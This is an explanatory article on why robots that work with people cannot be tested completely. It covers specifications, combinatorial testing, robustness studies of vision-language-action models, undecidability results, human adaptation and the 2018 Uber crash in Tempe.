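# Why robots that work with people cannot be tested completely, and what can justify trusting them

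## What does it mean to verify a robot that works with people?

Human-robot interaction is any situation in which a robot and a person affect each other's actions, by contact, by sharing space or by communicating. Examples include a worker taking parts from a robot arm and a pedestrian hesitating at the kerb because a driverless car has slowed down. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Engineers have long done this for aircraft controls and for machines behind fences, where they know fairly well what conditions the system will face. People are harder to plan for because they reach out too early, change their minds, get tired and get used to things, and tests can cover only some of what they might do. How much confidence in a robot such tests can justify is still an open problem.

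### The robots in question

The International Federation of Robotics (2026), an industry body, counts robots using definitions from the International Organization for Standardization. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, in personal or professional use. Neither definition depends on whether a person stands within reach of the robot, so the official statistics give only a rough idea of how many robots work with people.

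Factories had a record 5 million robots in operation in 2025, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026. Most robots now in use repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What “Safe Robot” Means*, 2026). In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) class a robot in an assembly plant as automated, not autonomous, because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it does, including its decisions. The factory arms that matter here are those without a fence, which are much harder to predict because a worker can reach into the same space.

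Counts of robots outside factories are rougher, because they come from a sample of 238 suppliers that the federation does not scale up to the whole industry. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, plus 8,400 surgical robots and 34.2 million consumer robots. The consumer total consists mainly of mass-market household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners, which share a floor with people but can do them little harm.

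Humanoids, robots with roughly a human shape, are far fewer, but their number is growing fast. Sources disagree on the count. For 2025, the federation reports about 7,000 sales, all full-size models over 140 cm, while Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of more than 13,000 shipments. Small models probably explain much of the gap. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter figures, reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), bring the total for the first nine months past 38,000. Forecasts for the full year range from Counterpoint's figure of a little over 50,000 to about 82,000, cited by Rachman and colleagues.

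Many of these machines do not yet work alongside people. In the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, and 13% to manufacturing. In the third quarter, though, most of the growth came from humanoids that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places, a shift that probably matters more for verification than the totals do.

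Driverless cars also count as robots that work with people, because they deal with pedestrians and cyclists all day. The American operator Waymo has about 4,000 of them and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California, they completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, but people on the street still encounter them.

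General-purpose robot helpers for homes and care homes are mostly prototypes. The federation observes that current humanoids do specialized jobs and often need a person to steer them remotely. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who estimates that robots are five to ten years away from being part of daily life.

### The basic terms, and a cup of tea

Suppose a robot helper brings a cup of hot tea from the kitchen to an older person in an armchair. It holds out the cup, waits until the person has taken hold, and lets go. Two people can do this without thinking, but for an engineer the task involves most of the difficulties of the field.

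A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. "Be careful with the tea" is too vague, because nobody could tell exactly when the robot had broken the rule. "Open the gripper only while the person's hand supports the cup" comes closer. To follow this rule, cameras and force sensors have to detect the hand, software has to decide that the grip is firm, and motors have to open the fingers in time. Leahy and colleagues make the same point with a car that must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Perceiving, deciding and braking each need requirements in their own terms, and someone then has to show that the parts together satisfy the stopping rule.

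*Verification* of the tea robot means checking whether it obeys the rule about the gripper. *Validation* means checking whether the rule and the robot fit what people need in real use. A robot might follow its specification exactly and still be wrong for someone with a tremor, who can support a full cup for two seconds and then drops it. Verification would not find this fault, because the fault is in the requirement.

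The *state space* is the set of all situations that the robot, the person and the surroundings can be in. For the handover, it includes the angles of the robot's joints, the temperature and level of the tea, the position of the person's hand and the strength of the grip. It also includes whether the person is paying attention, whether the handle is wet and whether a cat is about to jump. Engineers always work with a smaller, written version, which can easily leave out too much. For example, a version with only physical quantities cannot express the requirement that a robot should help a person without helping too much.

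*Coverage* is the share of a chosen list of situations, or of the program's code, that the tests have exercised. A team that lists forty kinds of handover and tests them all has full coverage of its list, but the list may leave out a person who falls asleep with a hand still stretched out. Tests can also run every line of the handover program without ever including a wet handle. *Exhaustive testing* would mean running every possible case.

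Specifications usually mix two sorts of requirement. A *safety* requirement demands that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* requirement demands that something good eventually does. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, illustrate the pair from aviation: an aircraft's control system must never be in take-off mode and landing mode at once, and it must eventually reach cruising altitude. Engineers often write such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For the tea they might write:

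- safety: G (release → held)
- liveness: G (request → F delivered)

G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if ... then". The safety formula requires that the person is holding the cup whenever the gripper releases it. The liveness formula requires that whenever the person asks for tea, it eventually arrives.

Safety and liveness are both necessary. A robot that never lets go of the cup satisfies the safety formula but is useless. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a similar example from driving, where the safest way to merge on a motorway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which could take all day on a busy road. The technical sense of "safety" is also narrower than the everyday one. If the robot carried medicine instead of tea, a liveness failure could do more harm than a safety failure.

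No test of finite length can catch a violation of the liveness formula, because the tea might still arrive after the test ends. In his notes on a seminar by Michael Wagner, published on Robohub as *Developing trust in autonomous robots* (2015), the roboticist David Kohanbash recommends rules with a deadline, such as "within x seconds", over rules that say "eventually". Strictly speaking, the deadline turns the requirement into one of safety, since the robot has failed once the deadline passes without the required result.

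### Four ways of gaining confidence

Kress-Gazit and colleagues divide the available techniques into four and rank them from the most exhaustive to the least.

*Synthesis*, the automatic construction of a system from its specification, is at the top. Engineers might describe the person's hand as absent, touching the cup or holding it, and an algorithm would then try to construct a controller that satisfies the two formulas for every sequence of those three states. It could succeed only if the engineers assumed that the person eventually takes the cup, because no controller can guarantee delivery to someone who may refuse it for ever. The guarantee would not hold if the person never took the cup.

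*Formal verification* at design time checks an existing design against its specification. A program explores every behaviour of a mathematical model of the system, or a proof establishes that the requirement holds. The result can also be a counterexample, a specific sequence of events that violates the specification. In the tea case, a counterexample might be that the person touches the cup, the force sensor registers a load, and the gripper opens, but the hand was only resting on the rim. Engineers value counterexamples because they show what to repair in the design or the specification.

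*Runtime monitoring* checks the robot while it works. A monitor on the tea robot could measure the tilt of the cup and signal when it passes a set angle, and the robot could then stop or switch to a safer mode. Because the monitor checks only what actually happens, nobody has to work through everything that could happen. However, detecting a problem doesn't determine how to respond to it. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes on a vehicle. Something else has to decide whether to brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous conditions. If a robot is holding hot tea over someone's lap, stopping suddenly may not be the safe choice.

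*Testing*, in simulation or with real cups and real hands, is the least exhaustive method, and it guarantees nothing about cases that were not tested. But it can handle the most complex systems, and physical tests include things that no modeller thought of, such as the wet handle. One reason Kohanbash gives for testing is that some scenarios violate assumptions the designers did not know they had made.

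The order reflects a trade-off between completeness and realism. An algorithm can work through every case only when the model is simple enough, and each simplification removes something that a real person might do. A model that gives a hand only three states, for example, leaves out tremor. Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that engineers need a combination of techniques, and they regard the verification of a complete human-robot system as unrealistic. Engineers can, however, state their assumptions about the person, the robot and the room, so that everyone can see where a guarantee stops. The same article cites two projects that have already done some of this for handovers. One expressed handover behaviour in a temporal logic, and the other used automatic monitors to check robot-to-human handovers.

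### Trust and trustworthiness

Verification supplies evidence about whether a robot is trustworthy, not about whether a person will trust it. The older person in the armchair has not read the test results and may judge the robot by how it moves. Smooth movement may win trust that the robot does not deserve, while jerky movement may make the person snatch at the cup, which is a hazard even if the robot is reliable. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore want robots to be visibly safe as well as safe, even if that takes a considerable extra margin. Designers must also decide how far the robot's control program should rely on the person, given that people differ in strength and tire during the day.

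Trustworthiness also comes in degrees, and percentages can mislead. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day, 99% of them as intended, would make 100 mistakes a day. If the tea robot completed 99% of its handovers correctly, a person who drank four cups a day could expect a failure about every 25 days. That failure could be a late cup or a scalded hand, depending on which requirement the robot breaks.

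### The argument from incomplete testing

With these terms in place, the case that complete testing is impossible, and that robots must therefore adapt, runs as follows.

1. Tests sample. A test programme runs some situations and gives direct evidence about those.
2. The space of interactions between robots and people is too large to sample fully, and too open for anyone to list in advance.
3. The space keeps changing. People alter their behaviour as they get used to a robot, and a robot that learns alters its own.
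4. Testing therefore stays incomplete, however long it goes on.
5. The robot must therefore be able to handle situations that nobody tested.

Others have made parts of this argument. Kress-Gazit and colleagues stress how people adapt to robots. Leahy and colleagues doubt that testing can provide most of the proof, as do Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner in their work on driverless cars. Emil Vassev and Mike Hinchey are associated with the proposal at the end, that robots should learn and adapt to what nobody foresaw.

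The reasoning up to step 4 is fairly solid. Testing is incomplete because it can only sample from a space that nobody can exhaust, and even a full set of results would go out of date as people and software change. But incompleteness alone doesn't show much. Nobody has tested a pocket calculator on every pair of numbers, and people accept this because its designers can explain why the untested sums work like the tested ones. Such explanations are much harder to give for the tea robot.

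Step 5 is a proposal, and it does not follow from the other steps without further premises. If "handle" means only that the robot should do no serious harm in an untested situation, anyone who wants to put robots among people will probably agree. If it means that the robot should learn, adapt and still deliver the tea, the argument works only if untested situations will be frequent or harmful enough to matter, adaptation will improve the outcome more often than it causes new failures, and no simpler precaution would do. The last assumption is easy to doubt, because a designer who accepts the first four steps could serve the tea lukewarm in a cup with a lid and have the robot leave it on a side table.

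## Why can't every situation be tested?

The claim that complete testing is impossible can mean three things. There may be too many cases to run in a reasonable time. There may be cases that nobody has thought of, so they can't be listed. Or there may be no algorithm that can determine whether a robot always behaves well. Faster computers can run more cases, but they can't supply the ones missing from the list. The limit on algorithms probably matters least for the tea robot.

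### Too many cases to run

Suppose the team behind the tea robot picks twelve factors that could affect a handover: the temperature of the tea, how full the cup is, the type of cup, how wet the handle is, the position of the person's hand, the strength of the grip, tremor, attention, posture, lighting, background noise and clutter around the chair. Suppose also that five values are enough for each factor, so that the tea is cold, lukewarm, warm, hot or scalding. The number of combinations is

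5^12 = 244,140,625.

At one minute per test, day and night, the team would need about 464 years.

A real handover has even more possible cases, because tea temperature and hand position vary continuously and the five values only approximate them. The calculation also leaves out changes during the handover. If every factor could change once while the robot holds out the cup, the team would have to test every pair of starting and ending combinations. That makes 5^24 cases, which would take about 113 billion years to test.

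Faster testing helps, but adding a few factors can cancel the gain. A thousand simulators, each running one test a minute, would finish the original list in under six months. If the team added five more factors with five values each, the number of tests would grow 3,125-fold, and the same simulators would need about 1,450 years. Ordinary software has the same problem. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each, which makes 10^20 combinations. Most budgets allow a few hundred tests.

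### Covering every pair instead of every combination

The best reply to this arithmetic is that testing every combination is unnecessary. If a failure depends on only two factors, such as a wet handle and a trembling hand, any test that includes both will expose it, whatever the values of the other ten factors. If no failure depended on more than two factors, it would be enough to test every pair of values at least once. *Combinatorial testing* does this with a small set of tests called a *covering array*.

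A small example from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has four inputs that are each on or off. They have 16 combinations, but five tests cover all the pairs, and no smaller set can. For the tea robot, such a set could look like this:

| Test | Handle | Hand | Attention | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | steady | attentive | half full |
| 2 | dry | trembling | distracted | full |
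| 3 | wet | steady | distracted | full |
| 4 | wet | trembling | attentive | full |
| 5 | wet | trembling | distracted | half full |

Pick any two columns, and all four combinations of their values appear somewhere.

The twelve factors with five values each form 66 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,650 value pairs. Each test fixes a value for every factor, so it covers 66 value pairs. The team therefore needs at least 1,650 / 66 = 25 tests. The true minimum is a little higher because some value pairs have to appear in more than one test. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 29 as the smallest possible number for only seven factors with five values, and twelve factors cannot need fewer. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that practical sets can be two to three times the ideal size. Three times 25 would be 75 tests, which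 would take little more than an hour.

Larger groups of factors need more tests, but the numbers stay manageable. There are 27,500 possible triples of values, and covering them takes at least 125 tests. For groups of four, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists a set of 4,295 tests that covers twelve factors with six values each. The tea robot's problem is slightly easier, so three days of testing would be enough. The number of tests depends mostly on how many values each factor has and how large the groups are. It rises only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so five extra factors would add little testing.

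Whether this reply works depends on how many factors real failures involve. Kuhn and colleagues collected evidence from several kinds of software:

- **Medical devices.** US regulators recorded 342 recalls of software-controlled devices over 15 years, and 109 of the records were detailed enough to analyse. Testing all pairs could have detected 97% of those flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions.
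- **A web browser and a web server.** One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures in early versions of Mozilla and Apache. None needed more than six.
- **A NASA data system.** Across 329 error reports from its development, most failures again needed few conditions.

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device failure that occurred only when the altitude adjustment was at zero and the delivery rate was below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing each setting separately could have missed it. NIST has since looked at thousands of failure reports, and its *Our Research Program* states that all or nearly all of the failures involved at most six factors. If that held for every failure in a system, testing every combination of values for each group of six factors would be as good as testing everything.

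This evidence is good but has gaps that matter for robots. Fewer than a third of the medical recalls were clear enough to analyse, and simple failures may be easier to describe clearly, which would make them overrepresented. The results were least encouraging for the system most like a robot, NASA's Remote Agent, which was software that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Kuhn and colleagues report that testing all pairs found over 80% of some kinds of planning flaw in it, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. They also warn that the method may work less well where the order of events matters, and that for continuous quantities testers must assume that all values within a range behave alike. The tea robot has both problems. Nobody can know beforehand how many factors the failures of a new system will involve, which is why NIST's *Combinatorial Methods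 for Trust and Assurance* promises strong assurance but not that every defect will be found.

The newest robots give a further reason to doubt that most failures involve only a few factors. Many of them run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. A conventional program may contain a line that checks whether the altitude is zero, so it is easy to see how two settings could trigger a fault. A neural network has no such line, and thousands of pixels affect each movement. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, treats the idea that most failures involve few factors as an assumption of combinatorial testing. Testers can still apply the method to robots. *OGAM* (2026) combined actions, objects and destinations into instructions such as "put this object in that container", and covered all the pairs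 with a set that included 87 new tests. Covering all the pairs does not establish that the tests find most of the failures.

### What happens when disturbances come together

In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) examined how several disturbances at once affected six vision-language-action models. They used LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The six disturbances were a moved camera, different lighting, a different starting position for the arm, degraded images, inaccurate motors and a reworded instruction.

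The design depends on careful matching. Sawada and Kasahara fixed 400 set-ups, ten for each of 40 tasks. In every set-up, each model attempted the task once under each disturbance alone and once under all six together, at exactly the same strengths. They repeated this at three levels of severity, which came to 8,400 disturbed attempts per model. They then compared three measures of success:

- the *independent prediction*, which multiplies the six separate success rates;
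- the *conjunction*, which is the share of set-ups in which the model passed all six disturbances one at a time;
- the *simultaneous success rate*, which is the share in which it passed with all six together.

Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of set-ups under each of six disturbances, tested one at a time. If the failures are independent, the model will pass all six tests in 0.9^6, or about 53%, of set-ups. If the failures all fall on the same tenth of set-ups, that share is 90%, and if they never overlap, it is 40%. A tester can't work out which of these is true from the six success rates, because they are the same in every case. Even knowing the share wouldn't show how often the model succeeds when the disturbances occur together.

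Sawada and Kasahara describe two ways in which the outcome can change. In an *emergent failure*, the model passes all six disturbances separately but fails when they come together. In a *compensated success*, it fails at least one of them alone but passes all six together. Four of the results show how common both were:

| Model and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Set-ups with a changed outcome |
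|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the two kinds of change almost cancel out. Its success rate under all the disturbances at once was within a quarter of a percentage point of the share of set-ups where it passed every disturbance separately, although more than a quarter of the set-ups had changed outcome. Someone who saw only the totals would have concluded that combining the disturbances made no difference. VLA-JEPA's results at the mild level are more worrying for a tester. It failed only 13% of the set-ups under all six disturbances, but three quarters of those failures were in set-ups where it had passed every disturbance separately.

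Some of these changes could be luck. Three of the six models, including π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, choose their movements partly at random, so a model might pass six times and fail the seventh by chance. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for these three with a new random seed, and the share of emergent failures moved by at most 2.25 percentage points. That doesn't quite rule out luck, since luck would also produce stable percentages. The results for UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are better evidence, because neither model has this randomness.

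The experiment undermines combinatorial testing less than it might seem to. It is strong evidence against testing one disturbance at a time, but it compared single disturbances only with all six together. An emergent failure might need only a moved camera and dim light, in which case testing all pairs could have found it. Sawada and Kasahara acknowledge that they cannot tell which smaller groups caused the failures. They also worked only in simulation, and a failure in their tests means an unfinished task, which may not endanger anyone.

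Other experiments suggest that two disturbances together are often enough to cause trouble. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found statistically significant interactions between pairs of disturbances. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports five models that each coped fairly well with two disturbances separately. If the two had acted independently, the models would have succeeded in 63% to 87% of attempts under both, but they succeeded in only 9% to 13%. The size of this drop calls for some caution, because all five results are near 12.5%, or one task in eight, and the benchmark used eight test tasks. The pair may have made seven of the tasks nearly impossible for any of these models.

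Combinatorial testing is well suited to failures caused by pairs of conditions, but a covering array may run a given pair only once or twice. This is enough to find a conventional bug that appears every time its conditions occur. If a wet handle and a trembling hand together make the tea robot fail in one handover out of five, a single test of that pair has a four-in-five chance of missing the problem. The team would have to repeat its 75 tests many times, and would need failure-rate statistics to work out how many.

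Timing adds to the list of situations to test. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared changes made before a task with similar changes made during it. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the researchers moved the receiving object beforehand, but in only 29.2% when they moved it partway through. In a handover, the receiving object is a person's hand, which rarely stays still. The pattern was reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success when the change came before the task and 60.8% when it came during the task. A tester who recorded only "camera moved" would have treated these as one case.

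### Factors nobody listed

A covering array guarantees coverage only for the factors on its list, and different teams can define those factors differently. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on testing models that answer questions about images, makes this point about altered pictures and texts. If testers treat the altered pictures as values of one factor and the altered texts as values of another, covering all pairs means running every picture with every text. If they split each alteration into a type and a level, they need fewer tests, but the tests guarantee less. Two teams could therefore both report that they had covered all pairs, even though their tests guarantee different things.

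A factor missing from the list causes a more serious problem. *RoboVAST* (2026), which describes a system for testing robots at scale, distinguishes between the physical world and the representation used for testing. The representation contains only the features that engineers chose to model, vary and control. If nobody included the low winter sunlight that blinds the tea robot's camera, the team could run all 244,140,625 combinations without discovering that failure.

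Engineers use the term *unknown unknowns* for conditions that nobody anticipated or understood when they designed and checked a system. Leahy and colleagues expect them particularly in three circumstances. A robot may work in a setting other than the one its designers had in mind, such as a care home with thick carpets instead of a kitchen with a hard floor. The setting may change over time. The robot may also cause the change itself, for instance when a family rearranges the furniture to let it through. People also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. Designers cannot model aspects of the surroundings that they do not know about, so they have to rely on their expectations of what could happen.

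A condition missing from the test list can be simple. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed because of a numerical conversion error in its software. Kuhn and colleagues point out that one condition was enough to trigger the error, a higher horizontal velocity than that of the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4. Engineers could have found the error with one test at the right speed, but not by testing every combination of values from Ariane 4 flights.

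A more recent example comes from robot models, several of which succeed in well over 90% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tasks. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* changed things that the standard tests keep the same. When it removed the object that the robot was supposed to pick up, high-scoring models still made the movements for grasping it. When it replaced the instruction with meaningless text, the models moved almost exactly as before. When it moved the object, they still reached for its usual place. A tea robot with this last fault would hold out the cup to where the person's hand normally is, even if the hand had moved.

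Trials in real homes partly help, because a team can sample ordinary use and estimate how often the robot fails without knowing every cause. But a condition that occurs once in ten thousand handovers will probably not turn up in a few hundred trials.

### Questions no algorithm can settle

The third limit comes from the theory of computation. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. This result is known as the undecidability of the *halting problem*. Rice's theorem extends it to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Robots don't fit these classical results exactly, because they run in an endless cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and must produce some action each time round. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*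 (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) therefore proves two versions of the results for robots.

Their first theorem says that no algorithm can determine, for every robot with unlimited memory, whether its actions will always satisfy a given rule. The proof turns the halting problem into a question about a robot. In terms of the tea robot, it goes like this:

1. Take a robot that always releases the cup correctly.
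2. Give it an unrelated computation to work on, and let it carry out 100 steps of this in every cycle.
3. Program it to start releasing the cup too early if the computation ever finishes.
4. The robot now obeys the rule for ever if, and only if, the computation never finishes.

No algorithm can judge all such robots, because it would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This argument requires the robot to have unlimited memory, since an unfinished computation may take up more and more space.

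The second theorem drops this requirement and concerns a checker that works while robots are interacting. Before one robot sends an instruction to another, the checker has to determine whether the instruction will obey a rule, such as a law or an ethical code. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann construct a robot that consults the same checker about its own next move. If the checker predicts that the robot will obey the rule, the robot breaks it, and if the checker predicts a violation, the robot obeys, so the checker is wrong either way. The construction works against any deterministic checker that the robot can run or consult within its own limits of time and memory, even one that is not an ordinary algorithm.

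The result depends on several assumptions:

- The checker has to be right about every robot program that the programming language allows, including perverse ones.
- It must always answer yes or no, and may never answer "don't know".
- Robots can read one another's programs and current states, and can use the checker themselves.
- In at least one situation, a robot can send either an instruction that obeys the rule or one that breaks it.

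The last assumption is mild, but engineers can avoid the others. An inspector who wants to approve one tea robot does not need a method that works for all possible robots. The inspector can answer "don't know" when a program's safety is too hard to establish, reject that program, and keep the checking software out of the robot's reach. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest limiting which programs are allowed. The second theorem also applies poorly to handovers to a person, because a person has no program for the robot to read.

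A computer can check a small finite model completely, despite both theorems. Suppose a model of the handover combines the three hand states used earlier with two gripper states (closed or open) and three robot states (carrying, offering or withdrawing), making 18 combined states. The computer starts from the first state, lists every state that could come next, and repeats this until no new states appear. It must finish, because there are only 18 to find. If no step opens the gripper without the hand holding the cup, the safety rule holds for every run of the model, however long. The first theorem's trick fails here because a run of more than 18 states must repeat one, and the computer can detect the loop. The second theorem's trick needs a checker that the robot can consult, and this model contains none.

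A real robot's computer also has finite memory, so in principle the same method would work on it. But one kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 different states, a number with 2,467 digits, which is again too many to check. Engineers who use model checking, the automated form of this search, therefore work with much smaller and somewhat less realistic models.

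## Why do people make the testing problem harder?

In the 18-state model of the tea handover, the person's hand is absent, touching the cup or holding it, and nothing the robot did last week affects which. A real person remembers what the robot did last week and may act differently because of it. These responses make the system interactive as well as complicated. A jet engine is complicated, but its testers can fix the air temperature and pressure in advance because the engine doesn't affect the weather. The tea robot's testers can't fix the person's movements in advance, since these depend on how the robot moves.

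Recordings of people go out of date when the robot's software changes. Suppose the team films 1,000 handovers and replays the hand movements to test every new version. The people in the recordings were reacting to the old version. If the new one brings the cup faster, real people may flinch or reach earlier, and the replay won't show either reaction.

### What counts as good help, and for whom

According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, people create three difficulties: a good interaction is hard to specify, people adapt to the robot, and people differ from one another.

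Rehabilitation robots show why specifications are hard to write. A robot that helps a patient walk has to keep the patient upright, but it should also help as little as possible, because the patient benefits from doing the work. A robot that carried the patient's whole weight would pass every test for falls but be useless as therapy. Engineers could limit the support to, say, 30% of body weight, but the right limit depends on what the patient could have managed alone at that moment, which no sensor measures directly. The tea robot has the same problem if its user is recovering from a stroke and ought to practise lifting the cup.

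Interaction failures also vary in how much they matter. A robot that comes slightly too close makes a small social mistake, but one that drops an object it was carrying with a person may change how that person behaves around it for a long time. Counting each as one failure gives a total that means little, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues want specifications that rank failures.

Engineers can reasonably use one model for all robots of a type, but there is no model of a typical human. Kress-Gazit and colleagues think that even finding the right list of parameters for one may be impossible. How much this matters depends on the requirement. Some cars track the driver's eyes and suggest a break when the driver stares. Staring is a sign of sleepiness in more or less everyone, so one crude model is enough. But the ability to hold a full cup varies between people, and in one person it can improve or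 decline over months. Trying out the tea robot with twenty healthy engineers will therefore provide little evidence about whether other users can hold a full cup.

### How a reliable robot can outdate its own tests

Adaptation is probably the hardest of the three for a tester, because the robot's own success can cause it. With the tea robot, it might go like this:

1. In the first week, the person sits back until the arm has stopped, watches the cup and takes it with both hands.
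2. Nothing goes wrong for three months.
3. The person starts to lean in while the arm is still moving, and takes the cup with one hand while watching television.
4. The robot now encounters hands that arrive earlier and at other angles, and the person is less ready to correct its mistakes.
5. The test results, which came from cautious newcomers, still describe the first week.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the robot lets go too early once in 1,000 handovers, and a watchful newcomer saves the cup in 19 out of 20 of these cases. Tea then spills once in 20,000 handovers, or once in nearly 14 years at four cups a day. If the same person later saves the cup only half the time, tea spills ten times as often, once in 2,000 handovers or every 500 days, even though the robot hasn't changed.

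Making the robot more reliable would help less than the tests suggest. If engineers halved the number of early releases, tests on newcomers would show one spill in 40,000 handovers. The person in front of the television would have one in 4,000, five times the rate in the original tests. The extra reliability might also make that person even less watchful.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe the same tendency in machine operators, who cut corners and leave less room around obstacles as they become familiar with a machine. Such loops can also correct themselves. A near miss may frighten the person into watching the cup again, so their attention could settle somewhere between its first-week level and none at all. But if the robot rarely has near misses, this correction rarely happens. The loop becomes harder to predict if the robot is also designed to adapt to its partner. Kress-Gazit and colleagues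 suggest that the different driving cultures around the world may have grown out of this kind of repeated mutual adjustment.

Testing with people who have used the robot for months is a good idea, but it is slow, and the team may well have changed the software by the end of the trial.

### Proofs that depend on the person

Mathematical proof avoids the need to sample, but it doesn't avoid the person. Engineers who want to prove something about a system with an unpredictable input often use *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They state an assumption about the input and prove that the system meets its specification as long as the assumption holds. In the notation used earlier, the result has this form:

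(G assumption about the person) → (G guarantee about the robot)

Suppose the tea robot's gripper takes one second to open, and the engineers assume that a hand that has closed on the cup stays closed for at least two seconds. They can then try to prove that the hand is still holding the cup when the gripper lets go. If the person's grip fails after half a second, the tea can spill on them even though the proof is correct, because the proof only covers cases where the assumption holds.

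The proof therefore depends on what the engineers assume about the person. If they assume the person may let go at any moment, they can't prove that the tea will arrive safely. If they assume the person always watches and never fumbles, the proof is easy but applies to few real handovers. An assumption can also be true when the robot is approved and false three months later, for the reasons in the previous example. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore call for methods that detect such changes while the robot is working. For instance, a runtime monitor could measure how long each hand stays closed and signal when the times get too short.

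### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's limited safety case rested on two assumptions about people, and both failed within the same six seconds.

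One assumption was that pedestrians cross at marked crossings. The software predicted each road user's path partly from a likely goal, such as driving along a lane. It gave no goal to pedestrians away from a marked crossing, and the woman was crossing where there was none. The software could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object.

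| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object, either not moving or travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, first not moving, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
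| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when it detected her and at 39 mph when it hit her. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It also designed the car not to brake hard just to reduce the impact if a crash was unavoidable after that second. Uber left such emergencies to the operator.

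The other assumption was that the operator would be watching. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

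Uber already knew that people cross away from marked crossings. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. The software still did not account for them, although the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and more driving would not necessarily have fixed that. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere and would keep their history when their classification changed. In a simulation of the crash, the new version began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

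Tempe is weaker evidence for the feedback loop. The NTSB regards the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency, and cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when automation seldom fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, but the NTSB doesn't report how closely she watched on her early trips, so its account doesn't show whether her attention declined. Watching television at the wheel also plainly broke company rules, but she wasn't the only operator to break them. Uber seldom checked, yet it had caught 18 operators violating its phone policy in less than a year. Experiments on overtrust examine the link between reliability and attention more directly.

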